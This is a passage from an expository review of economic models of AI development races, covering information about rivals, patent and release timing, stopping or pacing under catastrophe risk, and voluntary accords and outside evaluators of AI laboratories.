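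For investment, the objection holds only if the developer imagines a small deficit. In the running example, two developers that know nothing about the gap each invest 0.28. Each invests 0.40 if both assume they are level, 0.24 if each believes it is behind by 1, and 0.05 if each believes it is behind by 2. They invest more than 0.28 only if the deficit they imagine is smaller than about 0.83.

Aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of situations in which one cannot assign probabilities, makes a developer race harder only if it is already fairly sure that the race is close. Suppose a developer judges every investment by the worst gap it considers possible, which is always the largest deficit. It invests 0.35 if it believes its rival could be ahead by at most 0.5, but only 0.05 if it believes its rival could be ahead by as much as 2, because at that deficit the race is almost lost.

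The objection is much stronger for safety. A developer pays for investment whether it wins or loses, but it bears the risk of an unsafe system only if it wins. A developer that believes it is far behind therefore has little reason to invest but good reason to cut safety. In Emery-Xu's model with η = 0.9 and m = 6, states with no information choose a safety level of 0.95, while a state that believes it is well behind a careful leader chooses about 0.27. If both states believed they were well behind a careful leader, the winner would cause a disaster about 73% of the time, compared with 5% when states have no information.

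That outcome requires both high enmity and a leading state that believes it is behind. At lower enmity (η = 0.3), the same pessimistic state would choose a safety level of about 0.87, since it would not much mind its rival winning safely. If only the state that is actually behind is pessimistic, its recklessness matters less because it seldom wins.

The pessimism does not appear in the no-information condition because two states that start from the same balanced prior cannot both expect to be behind. It does appear under private information, where a state with low capability correctly infers that its rival is probably stronger. The objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that secrecy between real laboratories is as safe as complete ignorance, and the models already include part of that danger.

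Mistaken pessimism on both sides needs a further cause, such as biased intelligence or a rival's boasting. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. The United States was ahead but raced because it thought it was behind. However, it was responding to false information as well as a lack of information, so the case does not show that a lack of information alone would have had the same effect.

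In reply to the commenter, the espionage report's author distinguished between secret techniques and secret achievements. Laboratories could keep their methods secret while letting rivals know roughly how capable their systems are. A clear leader would then know that it had time for safety, and the laggard could not copy its methods. The commenter asked how anyone would ensure that such disclosures were honest.

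Aoyagi's analysis shows why this is hard even with an independent evaluator. If an evaluator wants competitors to work harder and can choose its announcement after seeing the results, it will always announce whatever increases effort most, so competitors learn to ignore it. An evaluator that wants developers to be careful would likewise be tempted to report a wide gap whatever it found. For its reports to affect behaviour, it has to commit to a disclosure rule before it knows the results and let others check that it followed the rule.

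## Theory: when to invest and when to release

In most of the calculations so far, developers invest once and then find out who has won. In a longer race they can respond to each other's progress, give up, or choose when to release a product. Economists worked out the main results for patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and most of the profit.

### When a small lead ends the race

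A tiny head start can be enough to make a rival quit, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their simplest model, two firms pay the same running cost for research, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has already spent. The prize would cover the costs of one firm, but not of two firms that both kept going until the discovery. Each firm sees exactly how long the other has been at work. Suppose firm 1 started a week before firm 2:

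1. If both keep going, firm 1 is the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even against an active rival. From then on it will not quit.
2. Firm 2 is a week behind and still expects a loss at that moment, so it quits.
3. Firm 1 knows that it only has to hold out until then, so it does not quit earlier.
4. Firm 2 can foresee all this, so it saves its money and quits at the start.

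Discovery is random, so firm 2 might have had an almost even chance of winning if it had stayed in, but it quits because it can never become the favourite. This is called ε-preemption, where ε is the tiny lead. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds something similar in a race to a finishing line without randomness. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition can affect its behaviour only in the first stage.

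Several AI developers keep spending heavily while they are behind, so at least one of the model's conditions must be false for them. The prize may be large enough for more than one developer, or a developer that is behind may be able to overtake the leader.

Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways one firm can overtake another, which they call leapfrogging. If research has two stages, a lucky laggard may finish the first stage before the leader and become the favourite, and the former leader may then quit. Leapfrogging can also happen if each firm sees what its rival has done only after a delay.

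### How a delay lets the laggard catch up

In the model with a delay, firms move towards a finishing line in steps. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 1, sprint two steps at a cost of 3, or quit. Firms choose at the same time and see each other's choice only when the period ends. If both cross the line in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and they split the prize if they tie. The leader is one step from the line and the laggard is two.

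If the leader were certain to take one step, the laggard could sprint, tie and collect 5 for a cost of 3. If the leader were certain to sprint, the laggard would quit, but then the leader would not need to sprint. In the only equilibrium, both randomise. The leader sprints 40% of the time and otherwise takes one step, while the laggard sprints 40% of the time and otherwise quits. The laggard wins 12% of the time. Its expected profit is zero, and the leader's is 7.

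With a lead of two steps, the leader would expect 9, because the laggard would quit, unable to catch up before the leader noticed. To end the race, a lead must therefore be roughly as large as the distance a laggard can make up before the leader notices. Halving the delay in noticing halves that distance, and as the delay shrinks to zero, any lead is enough. However, a laggard can expect a profit if discovery is uncertain enough and the delay is long enough.

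### When progress is random

A developer that is behind also has reason to continue if luck can put it ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies races in which progress is random and competitors respond to each other during the race. In its main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same in a two-stage patent race, where both firms increase their research if the follower catches up.

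A three-round version of the running example shows why. Two equal developers compete in each round under the same formula and costs as before, with no head start. The first to win two rounds takes the prize of 1, and both see the result of each round. With s = 1:

- If each has won a round, the third decides everything. Each invests 0.40 and expects a payoff of 0.42.
- If developer 1 has won the first round, winning the second gives it the whole prize, while losing leaves it with 0.42. It is therefore competing for a difference of 0.58. Developer 2 gets 0.42 if it wins the second round and nothing if it loses, so it is competing for only 0.42.

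The leader invests more because it has more at stake. If the laggard wins the second round, it only gets to compete in an expensive third round. The table shows how noise in the round results changes this.

| s | Each in round 1 | Leader in round 2 | Laggard in round 2 | Each in a deciding round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

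When results are accurate, the laggard almost gives up after losing the first round. When results are noisy, neither developer would invest much in a third round, so reaching it is worth almost half the prize to the laggard, who therefore invests nearly as much as the leader in the second.

This pattern disappears if the developers learn the results only at the end. With s = 1, each invests 0.20 in all three rounds, even though the third may no longer matter. Each developer's average total investment is almost the same (0.60 instead of 0.59), but its expected cost falls from 0.079 to 0.060 because it spreads its investment evenly. In this example, too, both developers would prefer not to know who is ahead during the race.

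### Investing early to discourage a rival

If a laggard invests less when it sees that it is behind, a developer has an extra reason to invest early. Early progress raises its chance of winning and may also lead the rival to spend less later. In the model with a delay, with two steps to go, being one step ahead instead of level raises a firm's expected profit by 5, half the value of the prize.

The motive depends on how well the rival can see the progress. Suppose both developers in the running example invest twice, and an evaluator publishes an interim score in between. After the early investments, both expect developer 1 to be ahead by 1, but the true gap could be larger or smaller, with a standard deviation of 1. The interim score measures the gap with an error whose standard deviation is τ. A sensible rival treats a surprising score as partly luck, so if developer 1 makes one extra unit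 of progress, developer 2's estimate of the gap rises by only

1/(1 + τ²).

This is one unit for a perfect score, half a unit at τ = 1 and a fifth of a unit at τ = 2. The next table shows early investment when s = 1, assuming early costs follow the same formula as later ones. Its second column gives the discouragement effect as a share of the direct benefit of early investment.

| Error in the interim score, τ | Discouragement effect | Leader's early investment | Laggard's early investment |
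|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The laggard has a small incentive to do the opposite, to hold back and look weak, because the leader invests more if the laggard looks closer than expected. If both developers expected to be level, the two incentives would cancel, as in Aoyagi's model.

Neither side fools the other on average, because each knows its rival has this incentive and allows for it. The leader still has to make the extra investment, because its rival would otherwise take an ordinary score as a sign of weakness. The effect is modest here because a discouraged rival only cuts its budget slightly. It would be much larger in a race where one more step made the rival quit.

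### Choosing a release date

A developer that already has a working model must decide whether to release it or keep improving it. Suppose the model is worth 10 today and each further month of work adds 1. If the rival releases first, the developer also releases immediately, but receives only half of its model's value at that time. There are no other costs, and money next year is worth as much as money today.

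If the developer knows that its rival will be ready and release in month 10, it should release just before then and collect almost 20. Now suppose the rival's readiness arrives at random, at a rate of 10% a month. Waiting a month adds 1 to the value of the model but carries a 10% risk of losing half of it. The two balance when

0.1 × (value/2) = 1,

which gives a value of 20. The developer again plans to release in month 10, but the rival gets there first about 63% of the time. The developer's expected payoff is 11.8 instead of almost 20, although the rival takes 10 months on average in both cases. If the rate is 20% a month, waiting already costs as much as it gains when the model is worth 10, so the developer releases at once.

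Better information about the rival would let this developer wait longer. If it could always tell when the rival was about to release, it could keep improving its model until then and still release first. If the rival releases at a rate of 20% a month, the developer would wait five months on average and collect 15 instead of 10.

These plans are best responses to a rival whose timing does not depend on what the developer does. A real rival would also choose its timing strategically, so the plans are not an equilibrium.

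### When both developers can wait

Suppose both developers have models worth 10 that gain 1 a month, and both know it. If one planned to release in month 10, the other would plan to release just before. The first would then move its date earlier, and so on until both planned to release today. This is preemption, which means acting earlier than one would like to in order not to be beaten. If both release today and a coin toss decides who counts as first, each gets 7.5 on average. A developer that waits while the other releases would get 5, so neither wants to wait.

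In another equilibrium, both developers choose their release dates at random. Each releases at a monthly rate of 2 divided by the current value of its model. That rate is 20% at the start and would fall to 10% if the value reached 20. At this rate, the risk of being beaten exactly offsets the gain from another month's work. The first release comes after 3.3 months on average. Each developer expects a payoff of 10, the same as it could get by releasing alone today, so competition eliminates the whole benefit of waiting. If they could commit to wait until month 10 and then toss a coin to decide who releases first, each would expect 15.

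The random equilibrium requires values to keep growing without limit. If growth stopped at some date, neither developer would wait beyond it. Each would then try to release just before the other, leaving immediate release as the only equilibrium.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Secrecy slows this unravelling. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose innovations improve in random jumps that only their owners see. Each firm pays to stay in the race and decides when to patent, which ends the race. The firm that patents first gets more. All a firm learns about its rival is that it has not patented yet.

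In the equilibrium studied, a firm patents once its innovation is worth more than a threshold, and the threshold falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably made little progress and would need an unusually large jump to reach the threshold, so waiting is fairly safe. Later, the rival has probably come close, and any further improvement may lead it to patent, so each firm becomes willing to patent a less valuable innovation.

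For example, suppose improvements arrive about once a month and add 1 on average, being second halves an innovation's value, and research costs and discounting are negligible. Late in the race, a firm expects its rival to patent at its next improvement. Waiting a month gains the firm 1 on average but risks half its innovation's value, so the threshold approaches 2. At the start, a firm with an innovation worth 5 would wait, because a rival starting from zero could overtake it only with an improvement larger than 5. If improvement sizes follow an exponential distribution, fewer than 1% are that large.

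If both firms could see each other's progress, they would be as cautious from the start as they otherwise become only late in the race. In the example, they would stop by the time the combined value of their innovations passed 4. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that races last longer on average when progress is private. If a firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation, these races still end earlier than they would if the firms cooperated to maximise joint profit.

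A developer gains from seeing its rival's progress if the rival cannot respond, but when both can see and respond, each may release earlier. Leaks about unreleased AI models could therefore lead developers to release sooner, even if the leaks show that neither is far ahead.

Stronger rewards for the winner can delay disclosure. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, stronger patents raise both the value of patenting now and the value of waiting for further improvements. If research is expensive compared with developing the finished product, the value of waiting can rise more, and firms then patent later.

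### Being first or being right

A developer may also be unsure whether its product is worth releasing. The statistician Abraham Wald studied how long a single decision maker should gather evidence before acting. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) adds a competitor to this problem. Each of two players can pay to investigate a risky project, launch it, or abandon it. Launching is profitable only if the project is good, and the first to launch earns more. Neither player sees what the other has found or done.

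Investigation can produce conclusive good or bad news. Bai assumes that bad news about a bad project arrives faster than good news about a good one, so hearing nothing is encouraging. For example, suppose good news arrives at a rate of 10% a month if the project is good, and bad news at 30% a month if it is bad. A player that starts 50% confident that the project is good and hears nothing for five months becomes 73% confident.

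A player without a rival would investigate until its confidence reached a fixed level and then act. With a rival, Bai finds three kinds of randomising, depending on how confident the players are at the start:

- Pessimistic players choose at random whether to compete at all.
- Somewhat less pessimistic players investigate for a while and then launch at a random time.
- Fairly optimistic players may choose at random between launching and abandoning the project immediately, without investigating.

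The last kind of equilibrium exists even if investigation is free, because investigating still takes time and the rival may launch first. Two equally careful laboratories with the same views about safety could therefore release after very different amounts of testing.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model a similar conflict in AI. Each of two firms can release its product in the first of two periods or spend that period testing it privately. Releasing a product shows whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe product after one period. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other joins.

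Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period if its product is safe and pays 5 in liability if it is unsafe. A firm that releases early and alone therefore expects to lose 0.2 in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5). If testing detects every unsafe product, the firms maximise their joint profit if both wait. But if both products are safe, which happens 72% of the time when their risks have a correlation of 0.5, the firm that released early has a larger share of the later market.

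| Early firm's later market share | Expected gain from the larger share | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07 | Both wait |
| 75% | 0.18 | Both wait or both release early |
| 80% | 0.22 | Both release early |

In the middle row, the gain is smaller than the loss of 0.2 from releasing alone. But if the rival also releases early, the two share the market and the loss, so each loses only 0.1, which is less than the gain. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the fear of missing out. In the bottom row, releasing early is the better choice whatever the rival does.

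Similar technology can make premature release more likely. If the risks in the example were independent, both products would be safe only 64% of the time, and the gain in the bottom row would fall to 0.19. Both firms waiting would then be an equilibrium again.

Competition can also delay release when testing is unreliable and the risks are closely correlated. A firm can then learn from a rival's release whether its own product is safe, so each may wait for the other to take the risk, even when their joint profit would be higher if both released early. More accurate testing can therefore make a race to release either more or less likely. Test errors concern a firm's own product, so they are separate from both ranking noise and information noise about who is ahead.

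### Announcing or hiding a breakthrough

Developers can also reveal progress before they have a finished product. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can announce the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. If the firm keeps the solution secret, it can work on the second stage alone, but it risks having to share the first reward.

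In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, a firm announces a first-stage success if it comes early, hides it if it comes later, and quits if it has still not succeeded after a long time. Hiding becomes attractive because the rival is growing more pessimistic and may soon quit. An announcement would show the rival that the first stage can be solved and give it the solution.

While firms announce their successes, a rival's silence is evidence that it has not succeeded. Suppose a firm initially gives the first stage a 50% chance of being possible, and a possible stage takes 10 months on average to solve. After six months, the firm's own failure would lower that chance to 35%. If its rival would have announced a success but has said nothing, the chance falls to 23%. Once firms start hiding their successes, silence is weaker evidence of failure. An AI developer that interprets a rival's silence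 as failure could therefore make a serious mistake late in a race.

The order can reverse when further work makes a result more valuable. Song and Zhao point to another model in which players keep an immature result secret and disclose it once it has grown in value. This fits a developer polishing an AI model before release, while their own theory fits a research method that rivals could copy. They also note that legal and economic studies of patent races give other reasons to disclose, including showing strength, persuading risk-averse competitors to leave the race, and preventing a rival from patenting the same idea.

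A developer may also stop publishing results for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a single AI firm whose customers learn about its progress from noisy published results. The firm chooses between cheap updates and expensive new models, and decides how often to publish. It stops publishing shortly before a major change so that noisy results don't shift customers' beliefs at that point. Buhai predicts that published results should become rarer and less variable just before major releases, but does not test this. If the prediction is right, a rival that interprets silence as failure could be mistaken, because the silence could mean that a large release is close.

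## Theory: stopping or slowing when rivals are observed late

In the patent races and release games above, a developer that misjudges its timing loses only profit. If developing the technology could cause a disaster that ruins every developer, each has a reason to stop. But a developer that stops alone falls behind, and the danger remains because its rival continues. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh cite these remarks and use a two-firm model to study why such coordination is hard.

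### How far firms go when each sees the other stop

In the model, each of two firms advances at the same constant speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or probability of disaster per unit of time, depends only on how far the more advanced firm has progressed. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard is zero and they keep earning from what they have built.

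Suppose a firm's rival has frozen its technology, and the firm is deciding whether to keep developing its own for another month. Continuing would raise all the firm's future profits by some percentage, but might also wipe them out. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the probability of losing them. The discount rate does not affect this comparison, because the firm collects its current profits whether it continues or not.

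Let the two firms share a market of fixed size according to the logistic formula. After t₁ and t₂ months of development, firm 1's share is

e^(γt₁) / (e^(γt₁) + e^(γt₂)),

where the sensitivity γ plays the same role as Hirshleifer's η. Another month of work raises a firm's profit by γ times its rival's share of the market. With γ = 0.2, that is 10% when the firms are level. Let the hazard in month t be 0.01·t, so that it reaches 10% a month in month 10.

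Firms that are level will not go beyond month 10, because from then on another month is not worth the risk even to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops in month 10 therefore knows that its rival will see this and stop too, and it prefers that outcome to continuing.

The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Such a firm already has most of the market, so it has less to gain from another month. It stops when γ/(e^(γt) + 1) = 0.01·t, which gives t = 5.2 months. A firm with a more advanced rival has more of the market left to win, so the last firm to stop always gets at least this far.

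The table repeats the calculation for other sensitivities. Its second column gives the standard deviation of ranking noise that would produce the same formula if market share were the probability of ranking first.

| Sensitivity, γ | Equivalent noise | Lower bound | Upper bound | Disaster risk at the two bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 months | 4.0 months | 5 months | 8% and 12% |
| 0.2 | 9 months | 5.2 months | 10 months | 13% and 39% |
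| 0.4 | 4.5 months | 4.9 months | 20 months | 11% and 86% |

Doubling the noise always halves the upper bound here. It also lowers the lower bound if γ starts at 0.2, but not if γ starts at 0.4. The lower bound is highest, at 5.3 months, when γ is about 0.24. When the ranking is very accurate, a firm far ahead of a frozen rival soon has almost the whole market and little reason to continue.

Since the market in this example has a fixed size, the firms would do best to agree not to start. Each month that both firms develop adds risk and leaves their shares at one half. If progress also enlarged the market, they would jointly want some development.

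Where the firms stop between the bounds depends on how decisive the contest is. Fudenberg and Koh work out an equilibrium in which one firm has the role of stopping first. In their main illustration, both firms stop together at the upper bound unless the contest is very decisive. If it is, one firm stops earlier and the other continues for a while.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay averaging 1/ω. Even then, the rival does not learn when the firm stopped. Until it hears, it cannot be sure whether the firm is still developing or has already stopped.

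Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a simpler example, in which the hazard is constant and high enough that both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. If the unit of time is a year, a year of development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. The discount rate is 10%, and the hazard is 100% a year, so a disaster comes after one year on average.

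Each firm's future is worth 10 years of current profit if both stop now, and 1.18 years if both race forever. A firm that stops without its rival ever noticing gets 0.74 years, because it falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster. The table shows how the value of stopping depends on the delay in observing the rival, assuming that a firm stops as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped.

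| Average delay | Value of stopping first | Value if the rival stops first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 6 months | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |

With an average delay of 15 years in observing a rival, stopping first is worth no more than racing forever. If the delay is any longer, a firm that expects its rival to race until it learns of a stop does better to race as well. Endless racing by both firms is then an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Other equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so a long delay makes endless racing possible but not inevitable.

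In general, endless racing is an equilibrium when the detection rate ω is below

rα/(λ − α + β),

where r is the discount rate, λ the hazard, α the rate at which development raises a firm's own profit and β the rate at which it lowers its rival's. A greater hazard makes cooperation easier, because it makes racing forever worth less. In the example, the threshold is as long as 15 years because the disaster is so likely. A rival that takes that long to notice has only about a 6% chance of noticing before the disaster, but the reward for a mutual stop is large enough to make even this chance worthwhile.

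Faster news removes endless racing but creates a milder problem, because each firm may hold out for a while, hoping the other stops first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. The values in the table's right-hand column are always higher than those in the middle one, so each firm prefers to stop second and gain ground on its rival until the news arrives.

How long the firms hold out depends on the delay. With an average delay of one month, stopping second instead of first is worth about half a year of profit, but each month in which both firms keep racing costs each of them slightly more than that, so holding out for much longer than a month is not worthwhile. If the delay is ten times shorter, the advantage of stopping second is also about ten times smaller, while racing costs the same per day. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once detection is fast enough, the frontier's expected overshoot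 past the upper bound is at most of order 1/ω.

The guarantee is loose in practice, and the actual overshoot may be much smaller than the limit it gives. With the example's numbers, the guarantee applies only if news takes less than about 20 days to arrive on average. It limits the expected overshoot to about five months with a one-week delay and about 15 days with a one-day delay.

### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

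So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop if it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops. In AI, this could be a developer that does not believe in the danger. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, the possible outcomes fall into three zones.

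| Trust | Equilibria between willing firms |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both always race forever |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Both may stop at once, and racing forever is never certain |

In the high zone, the probability that two willing firms race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing. At 50% trust, this probability is at most 4.4%, and a one-month delay would lower that limit to 0.3%. However, if one firm is the type that never stops, the disaster eventually happens in every zone.

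Faster news moves the boundaries, but not always in a helpful direction. Suppose trust is 8.3% and the two firms have a common date on which willing firms are supposed to stop. A willing firm can stop on that date or keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Waiting for proof saves 0.44 years of profit if the rival is the type that never stops, but sacrifices part of the benefit of stopping together if the rival is willing.

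With an average delay of three years, waiting for proof from a willing rival costs 5.4 years of profit. After weighting by the probabilities, waiting costs 0.44 and saves 0.40, so the firm stops on the agreed date. With an average delay of one year, waiting costs only 3.1 years of profit, or 0.26 after weighting, because proof comes sooner. The firm and its rival then both prefer to wait, so neither stops.

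If news of a rival's actions arrives even sooner, a firm can gain by stopping first and letting its rival follow. With a six-month delay, stopping first against a rival willing to follow is worth 5.1 more years of profit than racing forever. Weighted by the 8.3% chance that the rival is willing, this gain is 0.42 years of profit, slightly more than the expected loss of 0.40 from stopping when the rival never will.

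| Average delay, with 8.3% trust | Equilibria between willing firms |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 years | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| 6.7 months to 2.3 years | Both always race forever |
| Under 6.7 months | Racing forever is never certain, because stopping first can pay |

A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore make matters worse, even when a larger improvement would help. This happens only within a certain range of trust. If trust is below 4.7%, stopping first is not worthwhile even with instant news, because the rival is too unlikely to respond.

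These trust levels are low because the assumed disaster is so close. If the hazard is 60% a year and the discount rate is 30%, the minimum trust rises from 4.7% to 27%, and the average news delay above which endless racing becomes possible falls from 15 years to 2.3 years.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A developer that pauses can usually start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' maximum speed. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, and positive once it goes beyond that level. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge.

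Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profit at a rate of 20% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard is constant once the frontier passes the safe level. When firms see each other's progress immediately, pacing can last only if the hazard is at least 5% a year. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 10%, racing whatever the rival does is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by pausing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

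In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about pacing by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows while its rival is committed to racing gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. It does slightly worse because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. Faster safety research helps by lowering the two cutoffs, which would fall to 2.5% and 5% if safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half.

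The paper then adds a fixed deployment lag, during which a firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race unseen. With a one-year lag, the firm gets half a year ahead of its rival. The rival never closes the gap because it cannot develop faster than full speed. It can threaten to start racing once it finds out, but this deters cheating only if the lag is short enough. The table applies the paper's condition for deterrence to the example, with a discount rate of 30%.

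| Hazard beyond the safe level | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Transparency matters most in the middle of this range. If firms consider the hazard too small, seeing each other's progress does not lead them to hold back, and if it is large enough, they will hold back without seeing it. Racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not ensure that firms choose it.

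The model with a lag assumes that profits and danger come only from deployed systems. If an AI system can cause a disaster while still in the laboratory, a firm that races in secret faces the danger sooner, which makes secret racing less tempting. But its rival is also exposed to that danger before the rival can react.

### How much the contest adds to the speed

Neither of these papers estimates how much faster AI developers go because they are competing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates this for a scenario with three laboratories. The scenario covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what fraction of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, and keeps that fraction fixed throughout. A catastrophe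 caused by any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, which Gan awards by applying the logistic formula to arrival dates. The contest sensitivity is 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time. This sensitivity corresponds to ranking noise with a standard deviation of about 24 months.

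Slowing down reduces the total risk by giving safety research more time. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of this, 0.75 points is three times the discount rate, because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The other 7.5 points come from the risk of losing the prize.

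| Scenario | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, contest half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing, contest twice as decisive | 15 months | 81% |
| No reward for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories first had to account for all the hazard they create, removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. The 91% figure overstates the contest's separate importance because the contest and the neglect of shared harm reinforce each other. The two figures average 65%, or 44% if the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

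Gan's inputs are assumptions chosen for the scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the contest sensitivity at the value that makes this an equilibrium. No such value exists if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%. Discounting and the neglect of shared harm are too weak to explain such speed, so the calculation shows how much laboratories would have to care about being first for the scenario to make sense. It cannot show that real laboratories care that much.

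Gan also considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately. None can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the coordinated pace. If they publish after a delay, the discoverer gets a temporary head start, which restores some of the competition.

### How ranking noise and late observation interact

Ranking noise and observation lag have opposite effects in these models. A noisier ranking lowers the upper bound in Fudenberg and Koh's model and the probability of catastrophe in Gan's. Observing rivals late does not change the reward for leading, but it makes restraint less attractive.

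A noisier ranking also makes late news less harmful. When two firms are level in the market-share example, progress raises a firm's profit at the same rate as it lowers its rival's, so α equals β. The detection rate needed to rule out endless racing is then rα/λ. Doubling the noise halves α and therefore halves this rate, so endless racing can still be ruled out when news is twice as slow.

A detailed public score from an evaluator can shorten the lag before rivals observe each other, but it can also make the contest more decisive, as in Emery-Xu's model. In the market-share example, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 would move the upper bound from 10 months to 20, which could easily outweigh the benefit of a shorter lag. An evaluator could avoid this by telling rivals only whether a developer has stopped or kept to an agreed pace, which would shorten the lag without helping customers rank the developers.

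### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow capability work so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to embedded outside evaluators and that Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

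The paper names METR as an example of an evaluator that could track internal research and so shorten the lag. This works only if news of a sudden acceleration reaches rivals quickly, because the theory depends on when they hear of it. An evaluator bound by the kind of non-disclosure agreement that METR worked under when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol might learn of an acceleration at once, while the other laboratories heard about it months later.

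Evaluators also need a speed limit to check against. A pledge to admit them does not set one, so rivals would not know which pace counts as a breach. A promise by two laboratories also does not show whether a third is willing to join. In Gan's scenario, if one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace without the other two joining it, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

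The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more signatories. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it asks each company to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. It also does not require companies to publish audit results, so it may not shorten the observation lag.

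Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up. The Accord could reduce risk by encouraging more safety work, but faster development would cancel part of the benefit. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing laboratories would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if the laboratories did the same safety work and also followed a common rule on speed.

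Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each laboratory would gain by breaking it. That conclusion depends on a simplifying assumption that laboratories choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows them to do so, and there a voluntary pace can last if the danger is large enough and the lag in observing rivals is short enough. An accord that added a speed limit and prompt reports to rivals might therefore work without legal penalties, but only among companies that take the danger seriously and expect the others to respond.

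## Theory: when developers can raise their own scores

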